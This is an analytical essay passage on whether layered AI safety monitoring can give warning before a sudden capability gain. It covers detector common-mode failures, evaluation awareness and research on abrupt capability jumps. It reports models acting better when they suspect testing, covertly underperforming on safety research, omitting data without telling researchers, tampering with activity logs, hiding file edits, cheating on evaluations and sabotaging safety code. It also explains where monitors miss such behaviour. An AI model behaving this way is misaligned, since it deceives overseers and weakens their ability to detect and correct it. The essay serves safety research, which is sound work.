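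This order makes sense if evidence of alignment accumulates from one phase to the next. It also means that the barriers weaken as the model gains access, so people have less time between a first sign and serious harm. Internal use is the awkward phase because the November scheme relies on real-time monitoring there, yet three weeks earlier OpenAI had said that paging was switched off for Codex, through which much of that use takes place.

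### What Anthropic and Google describe

Bowman's plan relies mainly on audits, with monitoring in support, whereas OpenAI's recent announcements put most of the new effort into monitoring. The difference is one of emphasis, since OpenAI also audits its models and Anthropic also monitors its coding agents. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic screens training data with monitors as one of several defences. In August the company cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held. That argument depends on the company's ability to notice when the safeguards fail.

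The evidence for Google is older and concerns capability tests. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. An alert level set below the dangerous level meets the timing condition as long as the gap between them is wider than the gain a model can make between two tests. Capability tests do not reveal what Google's agents are doing from hour to hour.

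At all three companies, the layers that can give warning before any dangerous act run only occasionally, while those that run continuously can mostly give warning only once the model is acting. The table gives the usual case for each layer.

| Layer | Type of sign | When the sign comes | How often it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from smaller models | Trends in ability and behaviour | Before the large run | Once per increase in scale |
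| Capability tests | Dangerous ability | Before the act | At intervals |
| Alignment audits | Unwanted aims, or misconduct under test | Before the act | At chosen points in training and before release |
| Interpretability | Internal evidence of unwanted aims | Before the act | Usually with each audit |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Written plans and signs of misconduct | Before or during the act, though the review may come later | At OpenAI, after each turn in frontier training |
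| Classifiers on internal activity | Internal patterns linked to misconduct | During the act | At every token, where they run |
| Security logs | Connections, logins and other traces | During or after the act | Continuous recording, with review later |
| Monitoring after release | Failures in real use | During or after the act | Ongoing, for the traffic covered |
| Sandbox | None; it delays the act | Not applicable | Not applicable |

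## Estimating how often all the layers miss the same thing

Five detectors are better than one only if they miss different things. Layers that detect trouble can all fail together, just as layers that prevent it can, because they may share blind spots. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one condition makes several layers fail together. These failures are harder to notice among detectors, because a failed barrier usually leaves some damage to find, while a detector that misses something looks the same as one with nothing to detect.

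### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose a developer has five detectors and each misses 20 percent of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given dangerous case is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,100.

If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects all five, each detector still misses 20 percent of cases, but the shared cause makes them all miss in 2 percent of cases. Independent misses add only another 0.02 percent, so the total is about 2 percent. This is about 63 times the rate if all misses were independent.

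Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model and use it for backup equipment such as pumps and generators. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that has a common cause. If each of n detectors misses a fraction q of cases, then approximately:

chance that all n miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

| Detectors, each missing 20 percent | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
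|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 2.02% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.00% |

Adding a second and third detector substantially lowers the chance of a complete miss in both columns. With a shared cause, however, that chance never falls below βq, here 2 percent, no matter how many similar detectors the developer adds. Whether about half a dozen bumpers would suffice, as Sam Bowman expects, therefore depends much more on β than on the exact number of bumpers.

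A developer can estimate β by planting examples of misconduct and recording which detectors miss which ones. In 1,000 planted cases, five independent detectors of this quality would all miss the same case 0.3 times on average. If a tenth of each detector's misses were shared by all five, there would be about 20 joint misses. Finding no joint misses in 150 cases would be fairly strong evidence against a joint miss rate of 2 percent, because that rate would produce at least one 95 percent of the time.

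Planted cases reveal only the shared causes that somebody thought to plant, and they come from today's models. If a sudden gain in capability would itself make all the layers fail together, the developer's records contain no example of it. β could be 0.1 for ordinary misconduct and close to 1 for a sudden gain in capability, which is the case that worries the critics.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

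Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn looked for shared causes of this kind in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They chose seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make a technique fail. For each pair, they judged from published research whether the condition threatens the technique. They ran no experiments and call the analysis highly exploratory.

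One of the seven conditions is extreme or discontinuous gains in capability. The table gives their judgement on it for each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Exposed to extreme or discontinuous gains? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours what they approve | Yes | People cannot judge work far beyond their own skill |
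| Learning from AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | Yes | After a jump, the rater may be much weaker than the model |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | After a jump, the current generation may be too weak to supervise the next |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner | Yes | The judge may be unable to follow the argument |
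| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Unclear in their summary grid, yes in their text | Goal-seeking might emerge anyway, and even a chatbot might manipulate people |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | No | It acts on whatever drives the behaviour, however capable the model |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and training passes on the combined skill | No | The person's choices govern which skills the AI learns |

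The other six conditions are:

- developers who will not pay the cost of safety
- deception that appears early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- narrow training on bad behaviour that spreads into general misconduct
- tasks on which judging an answer is no easier than producing it
- alignment training that generalizes in dangerous ways

The three techniques easiest to fit into current practice (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) can all fail under the same five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries high risk. They also conclude that political measures to shape AI development could be enormously valuable, because most of the techniques may fail under extreme or sudden gains in capability.

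Their category combines two different problems. They say speed is not especially relevant to human feedback, which fails once a model is too capable for its raters, whether that takes a day or a decade. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are more sensitive to a jump, because a supervisor slightly weaker than the model might cope where a much weaker one could not. Slower progress would therefore help those two methods much more than it would help human feedback.

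Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, alignment training that generalizes dangerously. A sharp left turn combines that weakness with a sudden gain in capability. By Dung and Mai's judgements, each of the seven techniques is exposed to at least one of these two problems, if Scientist AI counts as exposed to capability gains.

This bears only indirectly on warnings, because the paper sets aside monitoring and safety evaluations, and a monitor can work on a model whose alignment training has failed. Two of its arguments still seem to carry over. An AI reviewer checking a much stronger model faces the same difficulty as an AI rater training one. Classifiers on internal activity read the same kind of patterns that representation engineering alters, so they may hold up better after a jump in capability than a reviewer that has to understand the model's work. But Dung and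 Mai caution that a model that became deceptive before anyone applied representation engineering might be able to trick it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion or knowledge that someone is testing it, is the clearest shared cause of missed warnings across layers in current models. A capability test, a fixed alignment test and an adversarial audit look for different things, but they all put the model in a staged situation. A model that recognised staged situations and behaved better in them would pass all three for the same reason. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models independently of their developers, warned in May that a system capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use.

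In some tests, models almost always suspect that they are being evaluated. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In 2025, two OpenAI models had mentioned the possibility in about 5 percent of cases or fewer. The tests differed, so the figures do not measure a trend, but OpenAI says that models get better at recognizing tests with each generation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the company's explanation that stronger models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation can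 therefore look artificial to the next, and a sudden gain in capability would make this worse.

A model can think it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it, using interpretability tools to look for cases in which a model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. By that measure, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored as evaluation-aware, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

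Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being evaluated. A research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, reports that removing signs of evaluation awareness from the written reasoning of OpenAI models raised their rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and that inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the forbidden shortcut 7 percent of the time instead of 34 percent, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and its author calls it very tentative.

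*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the best comparison with real use, matched a test of whether OpenAI's agents respect warnings with similar situations from anonymised records of real work. It found the opposite, with all six models doing worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 percent of test cases, compared with 5 to 24 percent in real use.

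Performance depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in an evaluation, performance did not change significantly. Naming the right purpose raised it substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases match real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

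The test overstated the risk from these six models, which is the safer error for a warning system. But the mechanism behind the error is worrying. If models do well when they correctly guess a test's purpose, a model that gets better at guessing will score better on every test whose purpose it can guess, without behaving any better in real use.

Evaluators have begun to discount good results accordingly. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research reached a similar view of its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Redwood Research, a safety research group, argues that developers should measure the few abilities that help a model evade detection, including evaluation awareness, and use the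 results to decide how far to trust an alignment assessment.

Bad results deserve more weight. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a model that attacked real people after concluding, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. They recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's result means this rule will produce some false alarms. But dismissing misconduct because the model "knew it was a test" is riskier, since the model may be wrong.

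### Work that was quietly worse

A second shared cause came to light on 20 August 2026, when OpenAI researchers reported trouble with GPT-6 Astra, then the company's flagship model. On safety and alignment work, the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, on evaluating sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese report on the study OpenAI published in November.

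To check the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of technically equivalent coding tasks, using variable names, function names, comments and documentation to present one version as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety versions and about 16 percent in the capabilities versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did essentially equally well on both.

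OpenAI's misalignment monitors had not flagged the behaviour in most of the sessions that the researchers complained about. The study's exclusions help explain why. Excluding every case in which Astra openly refused narrowed the gap from six points to five. Also excluding the cases in which its reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help narrowed it to 4.7, so a monitor that caught every open refusal and every stated decision would still have missed more than three quarters of the effect. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every case in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

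A monitor could flag every ethical doubt in Astra's reasoning, but people would have to read a lot of harmless reasoning. In employees' everyday use, 7.9 percent of Astra's reasoning on safety tasks contained such a doubt. That is about 32 times the 0.25 percent of requests in which it explicitly decided to withhold help and did not tell the user.

What revealed the problem was people who needed the work done and could compare the model with another one. Neither the complaint nor the matched test required Astra to be candid about its reasons. Something similar happened outside the company. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, relates that an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had noticed in September that Astra made subtle mistakes in videos about AI risk but not in his work for a youth arts charity. (One user's impression is weak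 evidence, but he was making the same kind of comparison.)

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. Its simplest explanation is excessive caution, which fits the finding that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI employee, quoted by thezvi, described the model as uncomfortable with work such as training other models to break their safeguards. Nate Soares saw the discovery as a surprise that shows developers do not know what is going on inside their models and should back off. Excessive caution seems more likely than strategic obstruction on this evidence, but the monitors would also have missed a harmful motive that left as little trace.

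The behaviour can also affect several layers at once if developers use the model to build them. In OpenAI's examples, Astra dropped some test samples from a safety evaluation and, in another task, left a grading model's reasoning out of an export, both times without clearly telling the researchers. If one model helps write the tests, train the classifiers and check the monitor's code, a single flaw in it can weaken all of them, even when the finished layers look quite different.

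The study gives some reason to hope for early signs, because the gap grew from almost nothing to six points over the course of reinforcement learning. A developer that had run the matched tests throughout that training could have seen it widening.

### Layers that fail for different reasons

Monitors that read a model's reasoning are losing some of their value. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. This makes detectors that don't depend on the model being candid more important.

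Security and network logs are the clearest example of a layer that can catch what others miss. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI asked the models about it, they said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, and that some had written hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. So asking the model and reading its reasoning could both fail on the same case. But when one model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from the open internet, the attempt set off a security alert.

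In the beta-factor calculation, adding a sixth detector that shares the common cause lowers the chance of a complete miss only from 2.02 to 2.00 percent. Adding a log that misses half of all dangerous cases, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to about 1 percent. Similarly, in alignment research, Dung and Mai would often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails along with them.

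Logs keep this advantage only while they stay separate from the other layers. OpenAI said in August that it was improving its ability to collect and monitor logs, but if the same AI reviewer reads both the logs and the model's reasoning, a weakness in that reviewer affects both checks. The model must also be unable to alter the logs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity.

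Interpretability and behavioural tests also fail for partly different reasons. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file, then removed the evidence and called this innocent tidying. The behaviour looked harmless, but researchers found internal activity associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. Researchers can also counter evaluation awareness directly by changing a model's internal activity during a test. Apollo Research asks for access to model internals for outside evaluators, who otherwise have to rely on behaviour and whatever reasoning they can see.

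Monitoring after release avoids artificial settings, but none of these layers covers everything. Logs miss harm that a model does through permitted actions. For example, Astra's poor work on safety research would not have produced a suspicious connection. Matched comparisons of finished work can detect that kind of failure without relying on the model's reasoning, although a model that recognised the comparison could take equal care over both versions.

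## Judging whether a sudden gain would show signs beforehand

Layered safeguards can warn of a sudden gain only if it shows signs beforehand. The claim that a sudden, general gain would show none rests mainly on Nate Soares's argument for the sharp left turn. He reasons from how intelligence works in general and from a single historical case. Researchers have since measured abrupt changes in real networks, though only in narrow abilities. Their results suggest that such changes often do show signs beforehand, but that people need to know what to look for to recognise them.

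### How the argument runs

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares starts from the premise that training on many different tasks teaches an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, much as the rules of addition are the same whatever one is counting. He compares these lessons to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. A system that has learned them can do things it was not trained to do. Humans, for example, reached the moon even though natural selection had never selected for rocket engineering.

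His next premise is that the well does not determine the system's aims. If a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But training does not correct an aim that merely happens to match the developers' wishes in every training situation, because that aim causes no failures there. He adds that becoming more capable damages whatever alignment the system had. A capable system can achieve almost any aim better if it keeps running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with its aims, and he expects the system to abandon the habit.

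The historical case is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Natural selection shaped apes to pass on their genes by giving them drives such as hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. Meanwhile, their abilities departed from the trend for other animals. With machines, humans far exceed every other species in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

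Soares, who discusses signs mostly in footnotes, expects models to do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, which will reassure people without addressing the danger. He compares this to chimpanzees, which learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. He sees no reason to think that this would make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes. If he is right, a good result on an alignment audit of a weaker model is worth very little. His view is also hard to test. He says he would reconsider if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a turn. He hopes he would recognize those thresholds when he saw them, but he can't say what they are, so developers can't monitor for them.

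Critics have mostly attacked the historical case. Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution: humans, unlike other animals, could pass on ideas in quantity. On this view, AI has no comparable leap ahead of it because language models already learn from an enormous stock of human ideas.

Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), reviews both sides and thinks Pope leaves out half of what made humans powerful, which is that they also judge which ideas make sense and build on the ones that survive. He defines the turn as the point at which AI systems do all of this for themselves in any field. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. An AI that learned in this way could become much more capable while in use, so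 checks tied to training runs would miss the gain.

Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models did not yet do this to any significant degree, and that looking at them could not settle the dispute. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, so his description of what models lack is out of date at least for mathematics, which was his main example.

### Why people might not intervene

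Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues divided the sharp left turn into three claims that people can dispute separately:

1. An AI system's capabilities will generalize to many domains without specific training in them.
2. Alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems will fail during this transition.
3. Humans will be unable to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

They say the threat would be worse if all the capabilities generalized at the same time, or in a discrete jump, but that it doesn't depend on either. Showing that AI progress is gradual therefore doesn't refute the sharp left turn, nor does finding an abrupt change in a network establish it.

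Layers that reveal trouble are aimed at the third claim, which could come true in two ways. People might not notice the transition, either because it is too fast or because they aren't paying attention. Or they might notice it but not make enough progress on alignment in time. The two can also combine.

The objection that there will be no warning applies only if the transition is too fast to notice. If nobody was paying attention, better monitoring could have caught the sign. If people noticed but could not align the system, they had a warning, but it was not enough. A pause is meant to help in that last case, because people can stop a system without knowing how to align it, as long as it still obeys the order to stop.

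Krakovna and her colleagues also suggested how a gain could become abrupt. A system might improve steadily at many skills but lack one that limits what it can do with the rest. When it acquires that skill, many of its abilities become much more effective at once. The missing piece might be an understanding of its own situation, a memory that lasts between tasks or a faster way of reasoning. Most of the dangerous ability would already be in the system before the jump, so a close enough examination might find it.

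Much of the disagreement about warning signs comes from using "sudden" to mean different things. A test score can jump between one model and the next larger one, an ability can appear abruptly within a single training run, or a system's effects on the world can change abruptly. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Jumps in a test score

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On tasks that test these abilities, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply. If skill at deception or hacking follows the same pattern, testing small models would reveal little about the next large one.

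Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the scoring produces most of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92 percent of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. For example, if a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, the share of perfect answers goes from 11 percent to 35 percent to 90 percent, but someone tracking p would see steady progress.

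Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, two AI safety researchers, applied this idea to sharp left turns. On seven BIG-Bench tasks where the usual score turned sharply upward, the probability models assigned to the correct answer had been rising smoothly. Perez and Nanda proposed that developers track the probability of worrying answers, such as power-seeking ones, in models still too weak to produce them. They later clarified that this could show whether a dangerous behaviour was coming, but not exactly when it would appear.

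The discussion that followed raised problems even for the more modest claim. Perez and Nanda had shown smooth curves only for tasks on which the score later jumped, and the curves for tasks on which it stayed flat might look the same. In one of Wei's examples, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together until training passed roughly 10^22 computing operations, and then separated. Before that point, a developer could not have told from the rise which answer would become more likely. It is also unclear what to measure for an ability such as breaking into a chip's built-in software, which has no single correct answer. Nanda added that he still expected abrupt changes to matter a great deal.

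Some researchers doubt that Schaeffer's result settles the matter. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine that it does not explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Several published methods predict performance on particular tasks, but they usually fit their curves to models that have already passed the jump, which does not help a developer who is about to train the first model to pass it.

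For safety, an all-or-nothing score is often the right one, because a program that almost breaks through a firewall has still failed to get through. A smooth measure is useful as a warning only if the developer knows what level of it corresponds to success.

### Jumps within a training run

Some abrupt changes remain even when the scoring is smooth. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten models of each size with different random starting points. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text.

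They counted a model as having learned the task once it rated the correct token most likely. The probability it gave that token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Models of the same size learned the task at quite different times, and some of the smaller ones never did, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded. The copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7 percent of training. Checks every ten steps might have shown a gradual change.

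The researchers then took a copy of the model from just before the leap and gave it some of the later copy's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on. Replacing the patterns in 16 attention heads, the components that produce them, recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy evidently already had nearly everything it needed, much as in Krakovna's account of a missing skill. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by comparing the two copies, and a developer watching the run live would not yet have the later one.

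*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on a linear scale of training steps, so they are not just a product of the logarithmic charts that researchers often use. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that testing a model's behaviour at intermediate points in training gives only limited assurance about the finished model. It also notes that changes inside a model need not happen at the same time as changes in its behaviour, so an internal sign could come first.

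In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found signs that preceded a sudden gain in a small network. They had trained it on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. The network memorised its training examples but failed on new ones until, much later, it quite abruptly began to get those right too. Researchers call this grokking. The team analysed the network's internal workings and found that it had been building a general method for addition while its score on new examples was still poor. They could measure this hidden progress only because they had worked out what the finished method was.

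### Forecasts made in advance

A sign found afterwards is much less useful than one that leads to a correct forecast. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether hidden progress could be used to make such a forecast. He studied induction, the ability to recognize when part of a text repeats and use what followed the first time to predict what comes next. Before models can do this, they build a simpler component, an attention head that looks back at the previous token.

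Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random starting points. Induction appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. The simpler component crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 percent of the run. An alarm based on training loss, the usual measure of a model's overall errors, ranked the runs equally well but went off only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Small early improvements at copying text did not predict when induction would appear.

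He also trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm correctly stayed silent on these. He then designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs in which induction could not form. When he required a sign in the model's behaviour as well as the internal one, the false alarms disappeared and the median notice rose to 1,900 steps.

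Across 80 runs, the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded:

arrival ≈ 1.19 × alarm

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the ability should therefore appear at about step 5,950, or between steps 5,550 and 6,800 using Howe's range of 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 500 gives only about 95 steps of notice, so abilities that form quickly give less warning. Howe fixed the rule before a final test, and it worked on all five models.

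This is the best evidence that an abrupt gain can have a usable sign, but the case is about as favourable as anyone could construct, because Howe knew which ability was coming and which component would come before it. He writes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A developer worried about an unexpected general gain would need something like a probe that works without being told what counts as success. Howe tried one in related experiments on grokking. It seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of notice, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test, and it turned out to have been detecting mostly his own changes to the training.

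The same experiments showed that an alarm calibrated not to go off under one training method can stop working when the method changes. AI companies often change their training methods and do not train 30 copies of their largest model to recalibrate an alarm.

### Jumps in effects on the world

A system's effects can change abruptly even if its abilities grow smoothly. If an escape takes 20 steps in a row, a model that completes each step with a probability of 0.9 succeeds about 12 percent of the time, while one that completes each with a probability of 0.99 succeeds about 82 percent of the time. Testing the steps separately would give early warning of this jump, but a record of past escapes might not, especially if the model could choose when to try.

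A change of prompt can also produce a jump, without any further training. In 2022, researchers tested Google's PaLM models on a puzzle called Web of Lies. With the standard prompt, models of every size scored about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. With a prompt that led them to reason step by step, scores rose with model size from about 45 percent to nearly 100. The largest model already had the ability, but its score with the standard prompt showed no sign of it.

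Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* that humanity will already have lost by the time a hostile superintelligence exists, so any disaster that serves as a warning shot will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People may draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say that the real danger was misuse and that they should hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

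They contrast this with the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the fire to its probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and changed their designs. They say AI developers cannot examine a failure that way and so retrain the model until it misbehaves less often.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is persuasive about how much people can learn from a weak system's accident. But to lead to a pause, a warning only has to give people good enough reason not to build a stronger system yet, even if it doesn't show how that system would behave. They allow for something like this when they describe a well-prepared international coalition learning to be more careful after a near-escape, though they think the present world is nowhere near that.

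How much researchers can learn before a sharp left turn also depends on how capable systems are when it first happens. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Adam Jermyn compares three possibilities. If the first turn comes while systems are still weak, researchers can watch alignment fail repeatedly and learn from it. If it comes only when systems are well beyond human ability, researchers will already have had powerful, aligned systems to help them prepare. He considers a first turn near human level the most dangerous, since it offers neither advantage. He therefore suggests placing weak models in conditions that encourage alignment to fail, so researchers can study a turn while it does little harm.

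Byrnes doubts that the whole transition will happen in one training run. He guesses that it might take a couple of years, though he expects people to waste that time. A reader of his review offered another reason to expect gradual change, citing Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. By that estimate, a 10 percent improvement in accuracy takes nearly seven times as much computing power. Byrnes replied that he was talking about a different kind of progress. The estimate describes how a given method improves with more computing power, whereas he expects the transition to come from systems that do open-ended learning on their own.

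### Misalignment that appears during training

All of this concerns capability. A sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail, and a few experiments have followed that during training.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a trick that works on one task can develop into a general habit of pursuing whatever the grader rewards, and sometimes into behaviour that takes the grader itself into account. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a model from the company's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests of its code. By the end of training it did so about 80 percent of the time, while a comparison model almost never tried. The cheating model also became more deceptive about its use of tools during training, and the comparison model became less so. OpenAI's researchers called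 this suggestive evidence of an early warning.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more abrupt case. Its researchers gave a model documents that described ways of cheating, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew could be cheated on. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on several other tests of misalignment rose sharply at the same point, so the cheating gave little advance warning of the wider misconduct. In one of those tests, the model tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 percent of the time.

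These experiments still partly support the case for revealing layers. The cheating was easy to detect, and it began while the model was far too weak to cause a catastrophe. A developer that stopped a run as soon as cheating rose sharply would also have stopped the wider misalignment. The gap in GPT-6 Astra's safety work likewise grew during training. But in each case the researchers could measure the misconduct because they already had a test for it and the models did not hide it well enough to pass. A model that became able to deceive just as its aims went wrong might show no such warning signs.

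### From rising ability to failing alignment

A forecast that a model will soon be able to do something dangerous does not predict that it will be inclined to do it. Howe could calibrate his forecasts because he had dozens of runs in which the ability appeared and others in which it could not. Nobody has runs in which a general gain in capability broke alignment, or matching runs in which it left alignment intact, so nobody can check how often an alarm for that event would go off falsely or miss it.

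A long record without trouble is only limited evidence that the next model will be safe. Suppose a developer has trained 20 successive models, each more capable than the last, and none suddenly lost its alignment. If the next model carries the same risk as each of those, the record rules out only a risk above about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. But the critics argue that the next gain may be unlike the earlier ones, in which case the record provides almost no evidence about it.

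Signs that a developer collects before the change also describe the system as it was then. In a follow-up essay, Soares imagines scientists scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution. They learn to decode the visual system, and their tools keep working as far as the primates. Then humans invent language and abstract mathematics, and the tools can no longer interpret human thoughts. He expects detectors that read a model's internal activity to fail in the same way, just when its capabilities start to grow rapidly. A detector powerful enough to interpret the more capable model would itself be dangerous, and its developers would have to ensure that it was honest too.

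The comparison leaves open the possibility that some internal signs would remain. Howe's precursor appeared in the earlier system and predicted the later one without having to explain everything the later one would do. Scientists who watched primate brains would not have needed to understand topology to notice that something unusual was developing. But Soares's argument does undermine confidence in a clean result, because a detector may find nothing either when a model is aligned or when its thoughts can no longer be interpreted.

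Byrnes gives a different argument for a similar view, that tests before release cannot give high confidence about a system that keeps learning. He imagines a demigod who designs humans, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and returns today to find them playing video games and taking contraceptives. Her tests were sound, but humans had since given themselves choices that did not exist when she ran them. Byrnes puts more weight on supervising the system while it works, which the demigod never did.

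A developer can avoid part of the problem by pausing whenever it forecasts that a dangerous ability is close, without waiting for evidence about alignment. It will then sometimes stop a model that would have remained safe, and it still has to know which ability to watch.

### Whether a general gain would be smoother

The experiments so far have all studied narrow abilities, such as copying a sequence or cheating on a test. A sharp left turn is a gain in many abilities at once, which could make it easier or harder to predict.

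If general capability is the sum of many narrow skills that arrive at different times, it will rise smoothly even though each skill arrives suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues' models learned the same task at scattered times, which is consistent with this. A developer who missed the signs of one skill could still notice the signs of others, and a broad set of tests would show the trend. But if many skills are waiting for one missing component, as Krakovna and her colleagues suggest, they could all improve together when it arrives. The developer would then get no earlier warning from other skills and would have to recognise the missing component beforehand.

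Nobody has shown which of these describes the most capable systems. Human history is some evidence for the second, but it is only one case, and it took place over tens of thousands of years with nobody monitoring it. The experiments make it hard to argue that abrupt changes never have earlier signs, but they don't justify a developer's assumption that it would recognise the signs of a general gain.

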